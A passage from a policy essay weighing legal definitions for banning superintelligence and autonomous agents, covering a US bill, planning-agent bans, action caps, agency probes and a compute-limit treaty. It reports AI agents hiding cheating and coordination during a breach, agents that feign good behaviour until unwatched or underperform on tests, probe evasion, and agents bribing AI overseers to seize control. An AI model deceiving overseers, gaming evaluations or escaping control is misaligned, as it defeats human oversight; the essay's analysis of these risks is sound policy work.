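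The same phrase appears in an earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, but their definition is much narrower. ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) shows that a system must have all the listed characteristics to count as a superintelligence. LegiSletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) includes among them operating autonomously for long periods, matching or exceeding human cognition across most domains, and potentially modifying itself to get around human control. Cognitive ability alone is enough to meet Sanders and Casar's first test, so they would ban a system that only answered questions, if its answers were good enough. Their second test requires agency, because the system must be able to carry out a plan.

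The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The sources disagree about what the list does. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems that display these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The first press release and its accompanying summary differ in a similar way. The release includes "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" in the ban, but under the summary, the new department would supervise the removal of such abilities, which suggests that the rest of the system could be kept.

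The difference matters because some existing systems show these characteristics. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination during the July breach, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A ban on systems that can deceive people would cover models that companies already run, whereas a list of warning signs would only help the department decide which systems to examine.

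### The first test and a current model

In a case over GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in September 2026, a prosecutor would have to prove that Astra at least matches humans across a broad range of domains or tasks under the 3 September wording, or that it is better than humans in most domains under the 23 September wording. There is no official list of domains for either wording.

Benchmarks, the standard sets of problems developers use to compare their models, mostly cover work that is easy to mark, such as mathematics, programming and exam questions. Developers also train their models heavily on that kind of work. Astra would probably look superhuman if a court drew its list from benchmarks, but it might not if the list also included calming a frightened child, noticing that a colleague is lying and running a restaurant for a year.

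Which human the model is compared with matters just as much. Suppose a court settles on ten domains, and a model beats the average adult in nine of them, the average professional in six and the best specialist in two. The model is illegal if the standard is the average adult or the average professional, and legal if it is the best specialist. The defence could also challenge the list of domains. If the model had beaten the professionals in mathematics, physics and programming, and the court agreed to treat those three as a single domain, six wins out of ten would become four out of eight. Half is not "most", so the model would be legal by the professional standard too.

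"Human" might also mean any one person. Nobody is a good lawyer, chemist, programmer and Finnish translator, so a model that was only competent at everything could outperform every individual in most domains and still do worse than the specialists in each one. If the people in the comparison may use AI tools, as most professionals now do, the standard rises with each new model.

Congress could fix much of this by naming the comparison group and letting the department publish a list of tasks, pass marks and test conditions. Developers could then check their models before release, but they could also train a model to fall just short in enough domains to stay legal. Making a model deliberately bad at poetry, for example, would not make it safer if it were still superb at hacking.

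### Proving that a system could disempower humanity

The second test has the same weakness as section 3 of the British draft. An American prosecutor would have to prove to a jury beyond reasonable doubt that a system had an ability it had never used.

The easier part of the evidence would come from the company's own files, where test results might show that the system can break into networks, obtain money, deceive its supervisors and avoid being switched off. The prosecutor would then need an expert to explain how the system could use those skills to overthrow a government, perhaps based on simulated attacks. Federal judges admit expert testimony only if it rests on reliable methods, and they may ask how often a method gives the wrong answer. No AI system has ever overthrown a government, so the expert would have no real cases from which to calculate an error rate. The defence would call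 its own experts to testify that the army could cut the system's power.

The word "undermining" in the first summary would make prosecution easier, but it is far too broad. A program that flooded the country with convincing lies about an election might undermine the government while being nowhere near able to disempower humanity. The press release of 23 September mentions only overthrowing the government.

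A charge of attempt might be more promising, because the penalties also apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the prohibitions. In US law, an attempt generally requires an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. If a company announced that it was building superintelligence and then started to train it, prosecutors might be able to act before the system existed. They would catch the companies that were most open about their aims first, and other companies would soon stop describing their work as "superintelligence".

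### Banning the catastrophe or its precursors

In September 2025, a year before the bill, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez criticised definitions like the second test in a post on the forum LessWrong, *The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome*. She objected to campaigners defining AGI as, roughly, whatever AI companies build that could lead to human extinction. She argues that a ban has to work before the harm occurs, and such a definition doesn't tell anyone beforehand which systems it covers. The authorities could be sure that a system was illegal only after the catastrophe, and until then a company's lawyers could always argue that their client was building something else.

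Hernandez would instead prohibit measurable precursor capabilities, as precisely as nuclear treaties regulate fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. She would also impose strict liability, so that a developer would be liable if its system crossed a threshold, whatever the developer had intended or known. She warns that if campaigners leave the definitions to policymakers, the result will be crude proxies such as limits on computing power. She expects companies' lawyers to look for the gaps and the companies to treat any fines as a cost of doing business.

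Sanders and Casar's bill partly supports her view. It includes both a limit on computing power and a definition based on catastrophe. But it also lists precursors, and its penalties go well beyond fines.

One commenter on the post, TsviBT, questioned whether a ban needs so much precision, since the law often works with vague terms. Juries regularly decide whether a driver was reckless or a police officer used reasonable force. When the discussion turned to laws against assault rifles, Hernandez replied that the campaigners behind them had presumably offered legislators more than the phrase "assault rifles". The 1994 federal ban did list specific models and features such as bayonet mounts. Legislators needed that detail, as Hernandez says, but manufacturers used it to avoid the ban by selling very similar rifles without the listed features. AI developers could use a precise list of precursors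 in the same way.

Another reply is that, under the second test, a system is illegal once it is *able* to disempower humanity, so inspectors could in principle find a breach before it does so. This answers Hernandez's point about timing but not the problem of proof, because inspectors would still have to infer the ability from lesser skills. Her precursors are closer to what tests can measure, which is a good reason to prefer them.

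Strict liability is harder to defend where the penalty is 20 years in prison. US courts presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a man could not be convicted of possessing an unregistered machine gun unless he knew that his rifle could fire automatically. AI developers often lack this kind of knowledge about their models, which sometimes acquire skills in training that nobody wanted or expected. Strict liability would encourage developers to test early and keep well below the thresholds, but it would also give an employee who discovered a forbidden skill a strong reason to keep quiet. It seems better suited to fines, the loss of a charter and orders to shut a system down, with prison reserved for people who knew what they were building.

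### When a criminal law is too vague

TsviBT is right that the law tolerates vague terms, but the US Constitution limits how vague they can be. Under the Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee, a federal criminal law is void for vagueness if it doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it is so loose that it invites arbitrary enforcement.

The leading modern case is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal law imposed longer sentences on people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, and one clause counted any crime that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". To apply the clause, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and decide whether that was dangerous enough. After trying to explain the clause in four earlier cases, the Supreme Court struck it down in *Johnson* because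 both the estimate and the threshold were too uncertain.

The second test is open to the same challenge. A jury would have to imagine an attack on humanity, estimate whether the system would succeed, and decide how likely success must be before the system counts as capable. But the Court also wrote in *Johnson* that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone really did. A prosecutor could argue that the accused had built a real system, with test results that the jury could examine. That argument would work better for the first test than for the second, provided that Congress specified the first test's comparison group.

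The new department could also help the law survive a vagueness challenge. Courts accept less precise rules for businesses when a company can ask the regulator in advance what is allowed, and the charter system would let companies do that once the department opened. Until then, the pause would cover most new models, and its threshold is a precise number of operations. Models already on sale are a harder case, because if the ban took effect before the department had issued any guidance, OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether Astra exceeds humans in most domains, and its executives could go to prison if they got it wrong.

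### Pausing before other countries do

Casar acknowledged in Roll Call that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a reason to make the rules mandatory, but it doesn't explain why the United States should pause before China does.

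President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States leads China "by a lot". If he is right about the lead, a short pause would do the country relatively little harm. A smaller lead or a longer pause would strengthen the objection, and the pause has no fixed end. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad. Export controls give Washington leverage that London largely lacks, because American companies design most of the chips used to train advanced AI. The controls might slow a rival, but the department would not learn from them what the rival was building.

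People who worry about superintelligence are divided over the bill. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to agree to a deal that each side could verify and enforce.

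In a UN speech, Trump promised to "only encourage superintelligence", though he seems to mean something different by the word than the bill does. Common Dreams reported that in the same speech he announced that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. If the bill passed, a court would still apply the bill's own definition, but federal agencies would be using almost the same name for AI in general and for the one kind of AI Congress had banned.

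## Proposals to ban agents by how they plan and act

The British and American bills define superintelligence by what a system could do to a government or by how it compares with people. Several groups of researchers would instead ban agency itself, prohibiting systems that plan far ahead, act for too long without supervision, or run code nobody has approved. A regulator can find out how a company trained a system and which tools the company connected to it, so this kind of ban could rest on better evidence than a guess about whether the system could defeat an army.

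### Long-term planning agents

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed a ban on long-term planning agents in "Regulating advanced artificial agents", a 2024 article in *Science*. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said the central example is an agent trained for long-term goals by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned higher rewards.

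Cohen's short argument for a ban has two premises. The first is that a very advanced agent of this kind will be extremely good at maximising its reward. The second is that securing the maximum reward requires removing anything that could interrupt it, including people who might switch the agent off. The longer version, in his earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, needs several assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and gather information whenever doing so is worthwhile. It must not rule out in advance that tampering with its own reward signal would benefit it, and it must be able to try this without losing much. It must also have some course of action that would succeed against us.

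The assumption about tampering is the easiest to doubt. Cohen observes that many people would refuse to enter a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. If human development can produce minds that care about more than their own reward, perhaps AI training can too. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but he argues that nobody knows how to build those agents on purpose or tell them apart from the others. The case for the ban therefore rests more on this ignorance than on a prediction that every capable agent will rebel.

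A regulator would normally reduce that ignorance by testing. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the Berkeley centre where Cohen was a research fellow, argues that to learn whether a system would escape human control, an evaluator has to give it a chance to escape. If the chance is real, the test itself may cause the disaster, but if it is fake, a capable agent may notice and behave well until its developer releases it. Cohen says that even if researchers published hundreds of papers showing that fake chances fool the latest agents, those papers would be irrelevant to the first agent that recognised the trick.

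This argument is strong, but tests are still useful. Failing a test, for example by trying to escape from a fake network, is good evidence that an agent is dangerous. Passing is only weak evidence that it is safe, and gets weaker as agents become more capable. Evaluators can also measure whether an agent is able to do something, such as break into a copy of a network, without learning whether it would do so if nobody were watching. An agent that recognised the test might underperform on purpose, but a high score would still be evidence of the ability.

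*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether that agent will run a dangerous program when it receives a particular input. The proof builds one agent for each possible input *y* to a certain reference system. All the agents are given the same fixed input, and the agent for *y* is unsafe on it exactly when the reference system is unsafe on *y*. An algorithm that could judge all these agents could therefore tell which inputs make the reference system unsafe, which no algorithm can do. The same reasoning shows that no procedure can list all the safe agents.

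The result is narrower than the title suggests. It rules out a test that works on every conceivable agent, but a test might still work on most of the agents that companies build, or on a restricted design that a regulator required. The result supports putting the burden of proof on developers, since a regulator can refuse permission for any agent that nobody has managed to check.

Cohen and his co-authors would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and would strictly control the resources needed to build them. In an interview, Cohen suggested that regulators list the dangerous capabilities that would let an agent escape, then estimate what resources and what kind of training could produce them. Anything clearly below that level would stay legal. So would systems that purely imitate people, because he thinks even a perfect imitator would not act in radically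 superhuman ways. Governments could stop development abroad by restricting access to the necessary resources or by signing treaties with verification. They should relax the ban as the science improves.

He acknowledged that the ban would catch some harmless systems, and he was not optimistic about drawing a tight boundary. When his interviewer asked about FLOP, he suggested a threshold of ten to the power of "20 something", or "maybe" 30-something. The upper end of that range would exempt every system yet built.

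The ban would still allow some useful agents. Cohen has designed one that works in a sealed room and pursues only the reward it earns before the door opens. A person in the room can talk to it and leave with what they learned, but its reward period has ended by then, so it gains nothing by influencing the world outside. Cohen concedes that businesses would find this inconvenient, and few would choose it unless the law banned the alternatives.

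### Whether a language model would count

A ban on long-term planning agents matters much more if it covers the language models that companies already sell. In 2024 Cohen called these models an "unholy hybrid". Developers train them to imitate human text, then adjust them by reinforcement learning, often using people's ratings. He considered them reinforcement learners, but not very strong ones, since most of their ability came from imitation. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues noted that much research was going into giving the most advanced models more agency and longer planning horizons, which would move them closer to the definition of a long-term planning agent.

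Suppose a company trains a language model on programming jobs that take 500 steps and rewards it only if the finished program works. The training strengthens whatever early steps lead to success at the end, which is close to what the definition describes. The company's lawyers could argue that the model only picks the next step and never compares two plans, and that no one can show it "expects" anything. That defence would be weak if the court asked what the training was for, and the word "designed" in the definition gives the court a reason to ask.

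The lawyers have a better argument about the word "long", because the definition doesn't include the number of steps or hours that makes a horizon long. A legislature could fix that by limiting the delay between an action and its reward, and an inspector could check the limit in the company's training records. But the company might then reward the model every 50 steps for progress towards the same distant goal, and end up with a very similar agent.

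The exemption for imitators also has a gap. A user could ask a model that had only imitated text to write 50 plans, score each against a goal and carry out the best. The model alone would be exempt, but the model and the user's instructions together would do what the definition describes. Cohen thinks someone might also be able to retrain an imitator towards a new objective and unlock abilities it had never shown.

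### A cap on unsupervised actions

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025), a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, agrees with Cohen and his co-authors about the danger but objects to their use of training compute as a proxy, the only specific criterion they suggest for deciding which agents are dangerously capable. Training compute works reasonably well as a criterion for ordinary language models. A common rule estimates it as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of a model's adjustable values and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion values and 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

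The estimate leaves out the computing an agent does after training, when it works on a task. An agent that explores thousands of possible moves before it acts may be far more capable than one would expect from its training compute. Osogami thinks that adding a limit on this later computing would not help much. An agent can save its results and reuse them in another session, so it is unclear where one calculation ends. It can also find a good sequence of steps by slow search and then train itself to produce the whole sequence at once, so that the same skill then needs very little computing.

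Osogami would limit the number of actions an agent may take in a row without human intervention. Regulators would allow 100 actions if there were enough evidence that sequences of up to 99 carry very low risk. A developer would submit a list of the actions its agent may take, the proposed limit and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Once the agent reached the limit, it would have to stop or consult a human. Osogami suggests that agents could count their own actions and shut themselves down, with legal penalties for companies that evaded the limit.

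The cap has the great merit that someone can check compliance by counting actions, but the evidence behind it may be poor. Osogami warns that an agent might behave well until a date fixed in advance, or until its supervisors stop paying attention. Such an agent would build up an equally excellent record at 99, 100 or 101 actions.

Counting actions also depends on what qualifies as a single action. An agent can write a program that sends a million emails and start it with one command. Osogami would count the actions that affect the outside world, such as commands to other software. He thinks an agent is not ready for release if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to show that each is safe. Applied strictly, that standard would exclude any agent allowed to run whatever code it writes.

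### Measuring agency inside a model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would measure agency directly, separately from intelligence. The two Harvard researchers propose three dimensions:

- preference rigidity, or how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across different tasks
- independent operation, or how far it proceeds on its own assumptions instead of asking a person
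- goal persistence, or how doggedly it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail

The measurements would come from the model's internal activity. A language model produces long lists of numbers as it works, and a "linear probe" is a simple statistical tool that learns which patterns in those numbers correspond to a given concept. Chen and colleagues had earlier used probes to find how a chatbot internally represented its user's age, gender, education and social status, and let users change those representations with on-screen sliders.

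Boddy and Joseph would build similar sliders for agency, running from −1 to 1. To set persistence, for example, the software would take the model's internal numbers at some layer, *h*, and replace them with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction associated with persistence. It would adjust α until a separate probe measured the level the operator had chosen.

If this worked, it would offer a way out of Cohen's testing dilemma, because an agent that keeps its intentions out of what it writes might still reveal them in its internal activity. Boddy and Joseph say that their approach still needs testing. Chen's probes detected what a model represented about somebody else, so a probe trained on stories about stubborn agents might detect that the model is thinking about stubbornness, not that it is being stubborn. A developer that knew which probe the regulator used could also train its model to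 score low without changing how the model behaves.

Regulators could use the sliders to set what Boddy and Joseph call hard limits, which are maximum agency levels similar to emission standards. Companies would have to stop developing or deploying systems that exceeded them. Boddy and Joseph don't propose a number, and their own examples show how hard it would be to choose one. For critical infrastructure, they suggest low rigidity and low independence but high persistence, because the system has to be reliable. If the law set a ceiling of 0.5 on every dimension, a power-grid controller that scored −0.8 for rigidity, −0.8 for independence and 0.6 for persistence would be illegal, even though it constantly asked for permission. A ceiling on the average of the three scores would allow the controller, but it would also allow a system with extreme persistence if its other scores were low enough.

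They also suggest separate limits for each industry and insurance premiums that rise with a system's agency. Measurement errors would do less harm under these measures than under a ceiling backed by criminal penalties. For example, an insurer that charges a little too much can correct the premium the following year.

### Full autonomy as the line

A ban could avoid fine measurement by covering only the far end of the scale. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, take this approach. All four worked at Hugging Face, the company whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into a year later. They sort systems into five levels according to how much of a program's course the AI model controls:

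| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing; the program prints the model's output |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which tool the program uses, and with what settings |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | The program itself, because the model writes and runs new code |

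"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" examines how 14 values, including safety, privacy and accuracy, fare as autonomy rises. It concludes that risk grows as people give up more control, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems.

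Their conclusion about benefits is stronger than their analysis. They found that assistance, efficiency and relevance to the user could all improve with autonomy, but they relied on earlier literature and companies' product descriptions and did not measure harm at each level. They also address the objection that artificial general intelligence would have to be fully autonomous, replying that people should still keep some control if anyone builds it. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also argues against full autonomy.

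The harder problem is where the top level begins. In Mitchell and colleagues' table, a model reaches it by creating and running new code. Programmers now use such models every day. Research cited in Hora and colleagues' 2026 study of open-source rules put adoption of coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, at close to 30 percent overall and 76 percent in new projects. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". A ban using that definition would not cover a coding agent confined to a sealed test computer.

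However, constraints come in degrees. A company might let its agent use ten approved commands, then a hundred, then everything except a short list of forbidden ones. The agent works within predefined constraints at every stage, although by the end they hardly restrain it. Laws often set sharp limits on things that vary by degree, such as driving speed, so the lack of a natural boundary doesn't rule out a ban. But nobody has built an instrument that measures autonomy the way a speedometer measures speed.

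### One model on both sides of the line

Much of what makes a system an agent lies outside the model. In Mitchell and colleagues' example code, a multi-step agent is a two-line loop that calls the model for each next step until the model's output ends the loop. The same model could answer questions in a chat window, draft emails for a person to approve, or run for a week with a payment card, a rented server and instructions not to consult anyone. An inspector who examined only the model could not tell which of these systems it would be used in.

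A ban on models that *could* run unsupervised would therefore cover nearly every capable model. A ban on running them unsupervised would be fairer, but it would make offenders of any customers who changed a setting to allow it, possibly millions of people. Boddy and Joseph's sliders don't solve this problem either, since a model that follows instructions and has access to a bank account can do more damage than one that resists them but has no tools.

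Mandatory permissions might be more practical. The law could require companies that supply payment cards, servers and email accounts to check that a person had authorised each agent to use them. This rule would control how an agent could affect the world, however its model worked internally, but it would not stop an agent that broke into the accounts it needed.

Several agents can also exceed a cap together while each stays within it. If the cap is 100 actions, 30 agents that pass their notes along can take 3,000. Osogami would count the combined actions of cooperating agents, which is feasible when one program directs them all. Agents without a common controller would have to report their actions to each other. He admits that he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. For example, one company's agent might post a half-finished hacking tool on a public website, and another company's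 agent might find and complete it. Neither agent would have broken the cap, and no person would have planned the result.

Using AI systems to supervise each other may not be a safe remedy. OpenAI's former plan for controlling very advanced AI relied on chains of weaker agents overseeing stronger ones. Cohen objects that if all of them are reinforcement learners, a powerful agent can always offer its overseers more than people can. If the overseers did nothing to stop it, it could seize control of the whole system and set each overseer's reward to the maximum.

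### Copying and self-improvement

Some campaigners would ban particular acts, however autonomous the agent is overall. A consensus statement from Beijing says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and several appeals from 2025 and 2026 make similar demands.

A ban on agents copying themselves without approval would have to define approval. Online services automatically start extra copies of a model when more people use it, and some agents hand parts of a job to helpers that run on the same model. Somebody approved these arrangements in general, but not each copy. If general approval is enough, a developer could comply by adding a sentence to its terms of service, but if every copy needs its own approval, ordinary online services become illegal. A narrower ban on copies that run on computers outside their owner's control would better address the fear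 that people might be unable to shut copies down.

A test for self-replication would need the same precision. If an evaluator gives a model its own files, a second computer and an instruction to copy itself, doing so shows fairly ordinary computing skills. A model that stole its own files, paid for a server and started the copy against orders would be much more alarming.

Self-improvement is even harder to define. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Still, they disagreed about whether red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments, were a good way to deal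 with it.

Even supporters found the limit hard to define. One interviewee, a forecasting researcher, said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it matches the danger people are worried about. A law banning AI systems that could complete a 40-hour research project alone would be clear, but a laboratory could evade it by dividing the project into two 20-hour parts and having a person start each one. An abstract ban on "autonomous self-improvement" would be closer to the danger but could cover almost anything. Another interviewee pointed out that software which makes other software run faster already involves a little machine intelligence. Osogami's agent that trains itself on its own best results would presumably count too. The British draft avoids some of this vagueness by making the test whether a person approved the research before each material stage.

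The interviewees also worried about checking compliance. A researcher at a leading company called it "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Enforcement of that kind could weaken people's power to govern themselves, which the ban is meant to protect. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected laboratories to keep models that can do AI research in-house, in which case inspectors would also have to look inside the companies.

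The interviewees also disagreed about timing. Governments may block useful work if they act too early, but waiting until the danger is obvious may leave it too late to act. One interviewee predicted that any threshold chosen now would look "pretty silly" later. Another, formerly at a leading company, called red lines the "dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is a fair defence of them, because it is harder to argue one's way around a crude rule than around an official's judgement. Almost all the interviewees supported some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how much research AI systems were doing.

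The study is more useful for the reasons it records than for its numbers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, recruited some of them through personal connections, and do not claim to have found a consensus. The interviews took place before the breaches of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

### Open-source projects that turn agents away

Some communities have already banned fully autonomous agents from their own work. Open-source projects publish their code and accept changes from volunteers, and many have received floods of plausible but worthless AI-written contributions. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examines the AI rules of 281 projects and organisations. Of these rules, 83.3 percent allow or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9 percent forbid it. But the paper also reports 26 bans on autonomous agents, several of them in projects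 that welcome AI when a person is in charge.

The sanctions are simple. Requests, a widely used Python library, permanently bans accounts that behave like bots, "whether they belong to a human or not". DSPy closes contributions from bots without review. The llama.cpp project, which develops a program for running language models, instructs agents directly to stop and to delete the project from their lists of targets. This works only on agents that read and obey the instruction, and those agents are presumably the least worrying.

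Vitest, a software testing tool, has a better method because its maintainers don't have to prove anything about the software that wrote the code. They label a suspicious contribution "maybe automated" and close it after three days unless a real person responds. An agent might still get through if it writes convincing replies or its owner answers on its behalf. DSPy tells agents to have their users submit the work themselves, which puts a person's name on it but doesn't ensure that the person has understood it.

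Other rules make detection harder. Some coding agents automatically add a line naming themselves as co-author of their work. The Requests project requires contributors to delete that line and take full responsibility for the code. The rule makes clear whom to blame but removes one of the few signs that an agent was involved. Nearly half of the 281 policies require people to disclose their use of AI, though the projects have not agreed on what to disclose or where.

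Hora and colleagues classified the rules but did not measure compliance, so their study does not show how many agents get past the bans. They say it is still unclear whether such measures reduce bad contributions without driving away good contributors. Maintainers decide which code to accept, so they can reject a contribution on mere suspicion, and if they are wrong, the project loses one piece of code. A government that wanted to imprison a developer for building an autonomous agent would have to find the agent and would need much better evidence.

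## A draft treaty that limits chips, training and research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, designed a draft treaty around the fact that inspectors can spot large AI data centres much more easily than banned agents. States that joined would track AI chips, cap the computing that anyone may use to train a model, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. MIRI proposes these limits because it thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods (*Summary*, 2026).

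The draft treaty has two versions. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the later one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. Both use Nvidia's H100 chip as their unit of computing capacity and set a separate limit for post-training, which means any training after a model's first large run and all further training of models older than the treaty.

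| | Online treaty | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training banned | above 10^24 FLOP | the same |
| Post-training banned | above 10^23 FLOP | the same |
| Reporting required | from 10^22 FLOP; 30 days without a reply normally means approval | from 10^22 FLOP; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Chips that must be in monitored sites | clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | the same, plus clusters with more than 1,280 GB of chip memory |
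| Speed of one H100 | 990 trillion operations a second | 989 trillion |
| Governing council | 15 states, deciding mostly by majority | at first only the United States and China, each with a veto |

### How the treaty defines superintelligence

Both versions define superintelligence as AI so far above human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". That is close to the second test in the American bill, and nobody could prove it in advance either. The drafters therefore added a presumption that anyone who trains an AI system beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. An inspector has to show only that the run exceeded 10^24 FLOP and was unauthorised.

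This presumption answers Hernandez's complaint well that nobody can know in advance which systems a ban defined by catastrophe covers. But it will often be false. A company that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a translation system would count as trying to build something that could wipe out humanity, and it would have no way to rebut that under either version. It would have to obtain an exemption beforehand, like those the drafters have in mind for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests.

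Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with current methods, and because it leaves a margin for better methods. The limit is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Anyone can download many of these, so no government could recall them, but the limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would stop people from improving them much further. Neither version specifies whether several runs on the same model count together toward the limit, so a developer might try ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, although inspectors could refuse to approve them.

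Two years earlier, ControlAI's founder had proposed a global cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). The proposal set a moratorium at the same 10^24 FLOP and a lower "danger threshold" of 10^21, above which developers would have to show that they were following safety rules. Miotti called both numbers "imperfect proxies" and wanted states to review them at least once a year. His treaty would also have banned possessing or using systems above the cap, including existing ones. It defined FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, so a developer that trained with shorter numbers, as most now do, could have argued that its work didn't count. MIRI's drafts prevent this by counting operations in whatever format the developer uses.

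### What sixteen chips can do

An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so sixteen of them can perform about 1.58 × 10^16. Dividing a limit by that speed gives the shortest time in which the cluster could reach it. For the ban on training, the shortest time is 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16), or about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds (two years). Real clusters are slower because chips spend time waiting for data, and 40 percent of top speed is a reasonable assumption.

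| Limit | 16 H100s at top speed | 16 H100s at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (reporting) | 7 days | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP (training ban) | 2 years | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues get the times in the middle column with a different calculation. They assume that the chips run at half of top speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast.

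Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and their owner would not have to declare them. The owner could lawfully train a small model every week or two. In six months, an owner who secretly broke the rules could give a downloaded model the maximum post-training the treaty allows with approval. Reaching the threshold at which the treaty bans training would take five years, by which time the chips would probably be obsolete.

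A determined cheat would hide more than sixteen chips. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 100 chips would reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in 117 days, 1,000 in 12 days and 10,000 in little more than a day. Their timetable for finding existing clusters roughly follows these figures. Officials would register clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. This timetable doesn't quite fit the agreement itself, which gives states 120 days to declare everything. A cluster of 9,000 chips could also pass the limit on the second day, more than a week before officials had to register it.

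A state that expelled the inspectors would be harder to stop. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the world's AI chips would give other states much longer to react. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI, and rely on monitoring and the threat of a response to deter a breach.

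### How the limit loosens

A limit on computing gets weaker as developers learn to do more with less. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, then *t* years after the limit was set, the largest legal training run would achieve what 10^24 × *r*^*t* FLOP would have achieved at the start. The table gives results for a threefold yearly improvement and for a sixfold one, to show how much they depend on the rate.

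| Years | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

Meta's Llama 3.1 used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, 40 times the limit. A legal run would match a run of that size after about three years and four months of threefold annual improvement, or two years of sixfold annual improvement. The largest runs use far more compute, though companies often keep their figures secret. A run that used 100,000 H100s for 90 days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume would perform about 7.7 × 10^26 operations, almost 800 times the limit. A legal run would need six years to match that at the slower rate of improvement, and less than four at the faster one.

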